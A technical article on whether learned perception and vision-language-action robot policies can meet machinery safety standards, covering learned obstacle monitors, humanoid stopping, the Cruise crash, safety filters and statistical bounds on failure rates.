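*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes a robot at the Korean company Neuromeka that inserted and soldered cables on 108 electric motors. It ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes on a production line with no fence, and workers came to load or unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes.

A laser scanner measures the surroundings in three dimensions, and a neural network estimates which 5 cm cubes of space contain an obstacle. The network doesn't have to recognise people. Neuromeka's researchers trained it mostly in simulation, with boxes of random sizes as obstacles, and added less than eight minutes of real recordings with nobody present. During the factory run, the robot stopped when more than 0.1% of a fixed stop zone (about nine cubes) was occupied, so a few fingers might not have stopped it.

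The team also designed a dynamic stop zone for robots with larger workspaces. It consists of spheres around the robot's links that grow as the links speed up. Their radius follows the protective separation formula, with a human speed of 2 m/s and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. For a link moving at speed v, the radius comes to

0.49 m + 0.1 s × v

To compare the designs, the researchers recorded scanner data and robot motions during the production of ten motors with workers nearby. They then calculated how much longer production would have taken under each rule than with no safety stops.

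| Rule | Extra production time | Added to a 159-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor with fixed zones | 9% | 14 s |
| Learned monitor with dynamic stop zone | 11% | 17 s |
| Stop when anything is within 20 cm of the table | 23% | 37 s |

The 11% is probably too low for a safe dynamic zone, because the formula assumes that the arm stops in 10 milliseconds. Stopping that fast from 1 m/s would require braking at about ten times the acceleration of gravity. With the 150 milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues assumed for a UR5 arm, the person's movement alone would add 28 cm to the radius. The assumed reaction time also looks short, since the network produces a new estimate only every 0.1 seconds.

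The paper calls the monitor a research prototype and doesn't report how often it fails to detect a person. Even if no dangerous failures occurred during the five-hour factory run, that would show with 95% confidence only that their rate is below about 0.6 per hour.

### Two computers with the same detector

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing redundancy. Its system runs person detection on two inexpensive computers at once. Each processes camera images independently and can issue a stop. The computers regularly signal to each other that they are running, and each monitors the other's supply voltage.

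The team timed 10,000 cycles across three scenes. The time from image to stop signal averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and the longest was 58 milliseconds. The paper calls this the worst case, but it is only the longest time measured in 10,000 cycles, which take about six minutes at this speed.

The team then deliberately caused faults. The system detected a frozen processor in 2 ms, a voltage drop in 38 ms and a lost signal from the other computer in 52 ms. Detecting a sensor fault took two seconds because the designers chose a long delay to avoid false alarms. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so safety depends on the other channel. Restarting a computer after a serious fault takes about 40 seconds, during which the robot has no redundancy.

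A large language model helped to write the safety rule during design. In the resulting rule, a person at distance d is safe if

d ≥ v_max T_stop + 1.5 d_brake

where v_max is the highest speed at which the person and the robot can approach each other, and d_brake is the robot's longest braking distance. However, T_stop covers only the time until the stop signal. The rule therefore leaves out how far the person moves while the arm brakes, and the extra half of d_brake is usually too small to make up for it. Take an arm that moves at up to 1 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop. With a person approaching at 1.6 m/s and a signal delay of 58 milliseconds, the rule requires 38 cm. The person and the arm could together cover 78 cm before the arm stops. Huang, Zhang and colleagues say that engineers must verify the language model's output, and this example shows why.

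The paper gives no rate at which the detector misses people. If both computers run the same network, they can also miss the same worker. The team describes the design as a path towards category 3 and level d, but doesn't claim certification. The pipeline from Thumm and colleagues has a measured rate of perception errors but no redundancy, so the two designs have complementary strengths. Running that pipeline unchanged on the cheaper computers would be difficult, because its image monitor alone takes 36 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor.

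### What certified sensors detect

Companies already sell 3D sensors with the ratings that these research systems lack. One is Sonair's ultrasonic sensor, ADAR. According to exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), its safety function is to detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability" in a protective zone and put the machine into a safe state. Like a laser scanner, ADAR doesn't have to distinguish a person from a box.

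Other products use time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance by timing how long light takes to return. Sensory Robotics (2026) announced SR-1, a system that slows an industrial robot as a person approaches and stops it if "someone or something" gets too close. Veo describes a similar product, FreeMove, which combines up to eight cameras with two computer boards that a safety processor checks. FreeMove adjusts the required separation while the robot moves. SICK's *safeVisionary2* page describes a single camera that monitors protective fields up to 4 m away.

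Radar sensors can work through dust and smoke. Inxpect's *SBV System Series Instruction manual* (2021) lists two main safety functions for its radar: stopping a machine when someone enters a dangerous area, and preventing a restart while something is moving there.

| Product | Sensor | Performance level | Category | Stated dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR | Ultrasound | d | 2 | Below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
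| Sensory Robotics SR-1 | Time-of-flight | d | 3 | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Veo FreeMove | Time-of-flight | d | 3 | Not stated |
| Inxpect SBV | Radar | d | Not stated | Not stated |
| SICK safeVisionary2 | Time-of-flight | c | Not stated | Not stated |

The Sonair failure rate comes from Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*. SICK's camera is rated one level below what ISO 10218 requires for most industrial arms, so it couldn't be the only safeguard for those arms.

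These failure rates have the same unit as the 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ from Thumm and colleagues, but a sensor's PFHd normally covers faults in its electronics, while their figure covers wrong predictions by a computer that is working correctly. A robot that relies on learned perception needs both figures.

Certification also involves testing whether a sensor detects what it should. For radar, Texas Instruments (2025) lists tests from the 2023 specification IEC TS 61496-5, including tests of detection capability, response time, position accuracy and interference from nearby objects or other radios. Testers can carry these out because the specification defines the target and the conditions, but there is no equivalent test for a forecast of where a worker will reach next.

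Certified sensors therefore already cover the chain from sensing to stopping, provided the robot can treat every object as a possible person and assume a fixed human speed. At a workbench, a sensor that only monitors a zone would report the zone as occupied for most of the shift. A system that measures distance, such as FreeMove, could let the arm keep moving, but the arm would still stop often because the system assumes the worst-case human speed. Learned perception could reduce those stops by locating each hand and predicting its movement, but none of the ratings above covers that task.

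Some companies and institutes are working on certifiable systems that recognise people. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* project is building a prototype that detects people in camera images and distinguishes them from other objects. NVIDIA offers a computing platform that reports hardware errors and protects the data link between sensors and computer to SIL 2, the counterpart of level d. The platform could provide reliable hardware for a person detector, but the detector's developer would still have to show how often it misses someone.

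## What if stopping is not safe?

Almost every guarantee described so far depends on bringing the robot to a standstill. That works for an arm on a bench, because its brakes close when the power fails and hold it in place without electricity, sensors or software. Some other robots can't stay safely in place without these.

### When a stop does harm

A walking humanoid keeps its balance through constant small corrections, so it falls if someone cuts the power. The Unitree G1, a humanoid popular with researchers, is about 1.3 m tall and weighs about 35 kg. A fall from standing releases roughly 220 J, while the limit that Thumm and colleagues use for a blunt blow to the chest is 1.6 J. Only part of the energy would reach a person beneath the robot, but even 1% would exceed the limit.

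When a car stops in traffic, the driver behind may hit it. At 25 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 90 m to stop. Developers of driverless cars therefore plan several fallbacks. In documents filed with a California regulator, Cruise (2024), then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, described fallbacks that depend on how severe the fault is. A car with a moderate fault pulls over at the side of the road. If it loses part of its main driving system, it slows down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it loses the whole system, it stops quickly in its lane.

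When a robot is holding something, the right response depends on what it holds. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load when the power fails. A care robot that freezes while lifting a patient out of bed leaves the patient suspended, and if its motors go limp, it drops the patient. An arm that has clamped a worker's hand has to let go rather than hold its position.

### The Siemens cell

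In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) looked for exactly where ordinary machinery certification fails for a humanoid. Machinery standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid that loses power can fall. The team calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

In the test cell, a G1 walks between two stations along a conveyor, picks up a one-inch cube and puts it down. The workspace measures 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closes off most of it, and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anything crossing it) guards the open side. If someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller (an industrial computer that checks itself for faults) sends a stop signal by radio. The radio protocol numbers the messages, adds checksums and sets a time limit, so the robot also stops if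 messages go missing.

Software on the G1's onboard computer receives the signal and commands the balancing policy, the program that keeps the robot upright, to make the robot stand still. The robot may move again only after an operator resets the system.

Siemens had already published failure rates for a similar emergency stop on an ordinary machine. The table compares the two chains.

| Part of the chain | Ordinary machine | PFHd | Humanoid cell |
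|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and emergency-stop button |
| Evaluation | Fail-safe controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Fail-safe controller |
| Reaction | Two heavy relays cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, onboard computer and balancing policy (no figure) |

The ordinary machine has 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour in total, fewer than level e allows. Detection and evaluation account for 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ of that, or 0.6% of what level d allows. An engineer would have to recalculate both figures for the devices in the humanoid cell, but they show that sensing an intrusion and deciding to stop are not the obstacle.

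Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for the whole cell because the reliability of the G1's reaction is unknown. The relays have a known failure rate, and once they open, the machine stays safe without further action. The G1's computer, however, has no safety rating, and nobody has established how often its balancing policy fails or how it behaves after a fault.

Level d would leave an allowance of about 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for the reaction. If someone breaks the light curtain once an hour, that allows about one failed stop in a million. The team interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the G1 reached a stable stand in all 12 trials. With 95% confidence, 12 successes show only that fewer than about 22% of such stops fail.

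The robot's stop also doesn't fit the usual categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, category 1 brakes under power and then cuts it, and category 2 brakes and leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to category 1. Category 2 seems closer, since the robot needs power for as long as it stands, but machinery standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

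### A machine that can walk towards the person

Ding and colleagues combined data-sheet values, settings and measurements into a timing budget.

| Stage | Time | Certifiable with existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Radio link delivers the stop signal | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Yes |
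| Robot receives the signal | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 300–1,000 ms | No |

The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That matches the table only if the radio link takes its usual 39 milliseconds. If the link takes the permitted 192 milliseconds, the total is 1.27 seconds. The slowest of the 12 trials took 1.3 seconds.

The final stage varies so much because the robot may be in the middle of a step. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it has to put that foot down in the right place first. In the simplest model of walking, that place is ahead of the robot's centre of mass by

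v √(z/g)

where v is the walking speed, z is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. For z = 0.7 m, this is 13 cm at 0.5 m/s and 27 cm at 1 m/s. If the conveyor is in the way, the robot needs a different step or falls. Braking harder doesn't necessarily help, because an abrupt halt can topple the robot.

Because the robot takes so long to stop, the light curtain has to be further away from it. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers just over 2 m in 1.27 seconds, so the robot would have to stay at least that far from the curtain. The cell is only 1.5 m across its shorter dimension, so if the open side is one of the long ones, every point inside is too close to a curtain at the edge of the cell.

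That calculation assumes the hazard is stationary. If the G1 is walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, it covers 14 cm before it starts to slow down and another 25 cm if it then slows evenly over one second, which increases the required distance to 2.42 m. If the robot then falls forwards, its head could land up to 1.3 m further on.

Ding and colleagues limit the problem by restricting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to. Both restrictions depend on the walking software, which is in the uncertified part of the chain, following its commands. The light curtain also triggers a stop if the robot itself walks through it, but the robot could travel 39 cm past the curtain before it stands still.

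### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot could avoid some of these situations if it knew in advance when it would be unable to stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this. For a state x, it predicts

V(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable final pose in time, without a fall or collision on the way | the stop begins in x)

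The robot counts as stoppable if this probability is above a chosen threshold. A monitor can trigger the stop while the robot is still stoppable.

The team recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then loaded the recorded states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and noted whether it succeeded. Most stops succeed and add little to the network's training, so the method collects more data where the network's errors are largest. It needed 42% fewer examples than uniform sampling to reach about the same accuracy.

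The table shows how often several versions of the monitor were right.

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal conditions | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, high floor friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, strictest threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| States recorded on the physical robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

High friction is a problem because the robot's feet grip instead of slipping a little, and the robot tips over. A new rubber mat at the workstation could therefore make the monitor less reliable. The correct answers came from the simulator, even for the states from the physical robot. In most of this task's unsafe stops, the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, so the results provide little information about falls.

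Sun, Pan and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the counterpart of level d. That would make sense for safety functions needed less than once a year, for which SIL 2 allows a failure in up to one use in 100. Machinery standards instead use failures per hour. At the strictest threshold, the monitor misses 0.62% of unsafe states and raises a false alarm in 38% of safe ones. If the robot had to rely on it in an unsafe state once an hour, it would fail 6.2 × 10⁻³ times per hour, 6,200 times the upper limit for level d.

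Ding and colleagues accept that a monitor can reduce the risk, but say that it doesn't by itself provide the evidence for a PFHd. Three of the four researchers also worked on the monitor, and their later paper is more cautious than the earlier one.

### The Cruise crash

A robot with more than one fallback has to choose between them, and a perception error can make it choose the wrong one. This happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the events.

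| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
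| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the impact either. But an attentive driver would have noticed it and checked before driving on.

The car's software detected a collision and used the positions of objects it had been tracking just before to work out where the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was lying mostly out of view of the car's laser sensors (lidar), which picked up only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact.

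The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the car started moving. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them.

Exponent found no earlier hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the fallback, because the software responded to everything other than a vehicle as if it were a vulnerable person. The critical error was in locating the impact. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so their record gave no warning of this failure.

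A car pulls over because stopping where it is can be hazardous, but pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. Designers could require positive evidence that the space is clear before a car moves after a collision. A car that couldn't see underneath itself would then stay put, which would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily and could be fatal on a railway crossing. Choosing the fallback is therefore a safety function, and an end-to-end guarantee has to cover the perception that the choice relies on.

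Cruise updated the software and recalled its cars. The US recall entry, *Cruise Llc*, lists 950 vehicles.

### Standards still in draft

No published ISO standard deals with industrial robots that have to balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

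ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, which normally has to pass two more rounds of voting before publication.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with any number of legs or wheels that could become unstable without power. It excludes robots that people ride or wear, and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid. A separate Part 2 will cover integrating the robots into a workplace.

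The revision of ISO 13482 is further along. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a final draft that covers personal and commercial robots and the conditions for physical contact with people. The draft excludes medical uses, so a robot that lifts hospital patients could fall outside both documents. ISO registered the draft for its final vote in July 2025, and it was still at that stage in June 2026.

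Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September on a guide that found none of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had been published. The EU's Machinery Regulation will still apply from 20 January 2027. Until a suitable standard exists, a manufacturer has to show directly how a balancing robot meets the regulation's safety requirements.

China is planning standards on a much larger scale. A draft guideline from August 2026 proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). These would cover areas including testing, key technologies, applications and safety governance. Public comment closed on 23 September.

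Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that by 21 October China's market regulator had approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how they perceive their surroundings. The perception standard has the prefix GB/T, which means it is recommended, not mandatory.

### Humanoids outside the fence

Manufacturers are developing humanoids to work near people before the standards are ready. On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

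Kneeling could solve part of the problem that the Siemens team identified. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, and if it is stable in that position without power, it has a passive safe state, as a bench-mounted arm does. To kneel safely, the balancing software must lower the robot without toppling it, and the sensors must detect the person early enough for the robot to finish kneeling. If kneeling took one second, a person walking towards the robot would cover 1.6 m in that time.

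Generative Bionics, another humanoid maker, is developing touch sensors for the robot's whole body. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. Touch sensors can limit how hard a robot presses on someone after contact, but they can't hold up a robot that is already falling.

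The required reliability is easier to see across a fleet than in a single robot. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility wants to make whole fleets safe. If 500 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year at the highest dangerous failure rate that level d allows, the fleet would average one dangerous failure a year. The Chinese government aims to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000, and a fleet of that size would average 20 a year.

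## Can robots driven by large learned models be given guarantees?

Engineers can program a robot that solders the same cables all day, but they can't write instructions for every job in a household. Developers of general-purpose robots therefore train a single large model to turn camera images and a request such as "clear the table" directly into motion. To build such a vision-language-action model (VLA), they usually take a network trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots at work.

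Language models produce text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. Google's RT models extended this to robot actions, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026). For example, developers might divide the gripper's sideways movement into 256 steps, each with its own token. If one command can move the gripper up to 5 cm either way, the steps are about 0.4 mm apart. OpenVLA outputs such tokens one after another, while the π models use diffusion, which refines random numbers into a short stretch of motion.

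### Separate modules or one policy

In the workbench pipeline, the pose network passes a wrist position to the forecasting network. Engineers can compare that position with a motion-capture measurement and write a contract that requires, for example, an error below 2 cm. A VLA has no such interface. Its internal numbers may encode the wrist's position, but training doesn't require this, and the encoding can change with every new version. Without an interface, a proof has to relate images directly to commands for a network with billions of parameters, and cover every image that might show a hand in the way.

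Uncertainty is also harder to measure in large models. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that ensembles of models this large take too much computation. They also ask what could count as out of distribution for a model trained on internet data.

One response is to keep the modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-driving research, credits modules with having clear tasks and failing in ways that engineers can interpret. After the Tempe crash, for example, investigators could trace the error to the software that discarded an object's history. The survey also warns that engineers may tune a detector for scores that matter little to the planner, and that the planner may receive a late or simplified summary of what the sensors measured. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*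 (2026) adds that separately verified components can still fail together if their assumptions don't match.

The alternative is to keep the learned policy and put a simpler safety filter around it. Engineers then don't have to prove anything about the VLA, and they can replace it without repeating the proof. The filter still needs to locate people, so this design keeps part of the modular stack, but fewer things need an error bound. If the VLA mistakes a screw for a washer, the job fails, but the proof that the arm won't hit anyone still holds.

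### A filter around the policy

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this design. A safety filter changes a proposed command as little as possible, while run-time assurance switches to a trusted backup controller when the robot is about to leave its safe operating range. Many systems combine them. At the workbench, one cycle might work like this:

1. The VLA proposes the next half second of motion.
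2. A separate system estimates the arm's state and the position of everyone nearby, with error bounds.
3. The filter checks, as SARA shield does, whether the arm could take the next small step and still brake without touching anyone.
4. If so, the arm takes the step. If not, the filter looks for a similar command that passes, or else falls back on the last braking manoeuvre that it approved.

The filter has to repeat this check far more often than the VLA makes a proposal, because people keep moving in the meantime.

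The proof holds for any proposal from the VLA, but it depends on the position estimates, the fallback and a model of the robot. The position estimates come from learned perception, so they can be wrong. If the filter's person detector builds on the same pre-trained vision network as the VLA, an unfamiliar glove could cause errors in both. The robot model has to include whatever the robot is carrying, which is difficult if the robot is supposed to pick up objects it has never handled.

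What a robot is carrying also affects its safe fallback. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3° and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3°. In the extra 0.14 seconds, a person's hand could move another 22 cm, so a robot carrying hot coffee needs a larger protective distance than one carrying an empty cup. Finding any safe fallback is harder still for a legged robot.

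The filter can also make the VLA perform worse. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that each intervention can move the robot away from the situations in its training demonstrations. The VLA's next proposals may then be worse, leading to more interventions. The paper proposes training on more varied demonstrations. This could help the robot finish its job, and the safety proof would hold with or without this change.

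### Hazards that depend on meaning

A collision filter may not stop a household robot from handing a child a knife. The filter checks the distance between the arm and the child, and may allow slow contact because the task is a handover. Unless someone has programmed it to distinguish a knife from a spoon, it treats them the same way. It also may not stop the robot from watering a plant above a wall socket, because the arm never touches the socket and the filter's geometric model probably doesn't include the water.

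Sinha and colleagues call this semantic safety. It depends on what objects are and how people use them, which geometry alone doesn't reveal. Their examples include giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. They consider it infeasible to list rules for all such cases. Filtering the robot's language input doesn't solve the problem either because, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*, an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a dangerous action.

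*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) explains that a filter can enforce a rule only if the action, the state and the rule are in a form it can evaluate. Some researchers therefore use a large vision-language model to identify hazards in the scene and translate them into forbidden regions or motions, which a conventional filter enforces. Tsai and colleagues describe a system by Lukas Brunke and colleagues that restricted an arm's motion differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. The system also blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

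A proof for such a system covers only the enforcement of the boundaries the robot is given. In 30 trials of a similar system, CORE, on a four-legged robot, the robot respected those boundaries, and the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place.

Tsai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp can pull the pitcher off the table without touching it. They suggest that if the cord is partly hidden, the robot should look from another angle or ask before moving the lamp. More broadly, they propose open-world safety, the idea that a robot should keep people safe in unfamiliar situations even when it can't complete its task. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments of its own.

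### Learning the unsafe set from images

Engineers can train a filter on images of accidents instead of translating hazards into geometry. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) call this a latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A neural network called an encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A world model predicts how z will change after each possible action. A classifier trained on labelled images gives a score ℓ(z), which is negative if an accident, such as a spill, is already visible.

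The filter also has to recognise when an accident has become unavoidable. It does this by learning a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all actions. Suppose nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is 0.5, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. V is then −0.2, which means that a spill is coming whatever the robot does. In practice, the filter takes over while V is still slightly positive and carries out the action with the highest predicted value.

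The team first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. The filter wrongly classified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where the exact controller avoids it.

Next, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. A block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it, over 50 runs each. In one example, the filter predicted the fall 14 time steps before the blocks had fallen.

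In the hardware test, the arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. The team trained one policy to lift the bag from the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it, and in three of those four runs it spilled only one sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy.

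The same filter worked with green and purple Skittles bags but failed to prevent spills with classic and peanut M&M's. Those bags are stiffer, so the world model's predictions were probably wrong. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the learned value can all be wrong. The reachability theory behind V would give a guarantee if all three were exact.

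Later work addresses some of these errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats very uncertain predictions as hazards and uses conformal prediction to set the uncertainty threshold. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with the next observation, then assumes the worst case within a range based on recent errors. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users change what the filter avoids by giving it an image of the unwanted outcome.

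### What the encoder leaves out

None of these corrections helps if the encoder discards the information that matters. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with an example that has one visible and one hidden quantity. The visible quantity stays constant, and the world model predicts it perfectly. The hidden one either stays at zero or grows exponentially until the system is unsafe. The latent state and the commands are identical in both cases, so no monitor that uses only these can tell them apart. A pan of oil heating in front of an ordinary camera is close to this case, because the image changes little until the oil smokes.

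If the hidden quantity settles down by itself, a guarantee can carry over from the latent state to the physical system, with an extra margin of

Lγ/α + D

Here γ is an upper bound on the error in the predicted motion of the latent state, L is how steeply the filter's safety value changes with that state, and α is the rate in the barrier condition. D is the largest drop in true safety between a reference state and any other state that the encoder can't distinguish from it. With L = 1, γ = 2 cm/s, α = 2 per second and D = 5 cm, the margin is 6 cm. D would be hard to calculate for a kitchen because the calculation requires the true state, including whatever the encoder left out.

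*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how conformal prediction can hide the same problem. A simulated ball moves through a maze with a randomly placed block. The filter rejects actions whose danger score is above a threshold, which the researchers chose so that the filter would accept at most 2% of hazardous actions. They compared three encoders: one trained only to predict the ball's motion, one trained to predict both motion and safety, and a separate one trained only on safety.

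| Encoder | Hazardous actions accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion only | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% | 4% |
| Motion and safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate, safety only | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% | 7% |

All three filters met the 2% target within sampling error, but the first accepted nearly one in six of the hazards caused by the block because its encoder had discarded the block's position. The average did not show this failure because many of the hazards involved walls. In all 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter gave the same answer for both scenes.

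With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and collisions fell from 48% of runs to 7%. That was still the highest collision rate of the three filters. The other two often stopped the ball before it reached either a goal or an obstacle.

The 2% bound applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, and the team leaves the actions of an actual planner to future work. Even if the bound held for a robot at work, it would fall far short of what machinery standards require. If the planner proposed one hazardous action an hour, the filter could accept one every 50 hours on average, a rate 20,000 times the upper limit for level d.

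### What the benchmarks measure

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark for VLAs with 75 tasks in five groups: grasping objects safely, interacting with people, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding hands that hold objects, and recognising dangerous instructions. Each group has three levels of difficulty, which for dangerous instructions range from openly malicious requests to subtle traps.

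The team used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for training. They left out the hardest level of every group and all the dangerous instructions to test the models on unseen cases. Training on varied demonstrations made the VLAs' movements safer, but the models still often failed to complete their tasks, partly because they planned poor paths and partly because they misunderstood what they were asked to do.

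Cui and colleagues tested eight VLAs on the four physical groups. They used the instructions to test two other models, which reason about scenes but don't control the arm. The results therefore don't show whether any one system can both refuse a dangerous request and keep clear of a hand.

Other benchmarks focus on particular kinds of harm. Tsai and colleagues say that ASIMOV builds scenarios from hospital injury reports and that OopsieVerse simulates damage from impacts, heat and liquids. They also warn that robots may lack the sensors to detect such hazards. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for simulated household robots, the models receive colour images, depth and the robot's own joint positions, so they may be unable to tell a hot glass from a cold one.

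Self-driving research has had longer to develop such tests. Guan and colleagues surveyed 114 papers, datasets and other resources. Many studies measure how far a model's planned path is from a human driver's recorded path. In these tests, the model's mistakes don't affect its later inputs, so a small steering error can't grow into a crash. The survey finds that these scores provide limited evidence of safe driving. It describes a shift towards simulations in which mistakes have consequences, and lists run-time safety assurance among the open problems.

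*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) found no evidence that general-purpose robots have operated unattended for sustained periods across a broad and explicitly validated range of tasks. It concluded that current demonstrations provide no general guarantee of safe behaviour over long tasks.

### How much a few trials can show

A team that can't prove anything about a policy can still run it repeatedly and bound its failure rate. If k of n independent trials fail, the exact 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is only 5%:

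Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n trials. In the Skittles test, k = 4 and n = 15, which gives p = 51%. The filtered robot spilled in 27% of its runs, but the data don't rule out a true rate of one in two. Even 15 runs without a spill would have shown only that the rate was below 18%.

It takes fewer trials to show that the filter helps than to show that the robot is safe. If the filter made no difference, a result at least as favourable as four spills with it against 11 without it would occur about 1.3% of the time.

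To show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a team needs 299 trials without a failure, or 473 with one. They have to choose the number of trials in advance, because the bound no longer holds if they check after every trial and stop when the result looks good. Teams that want to check repeatedly can use sequential methods designed for that instead.

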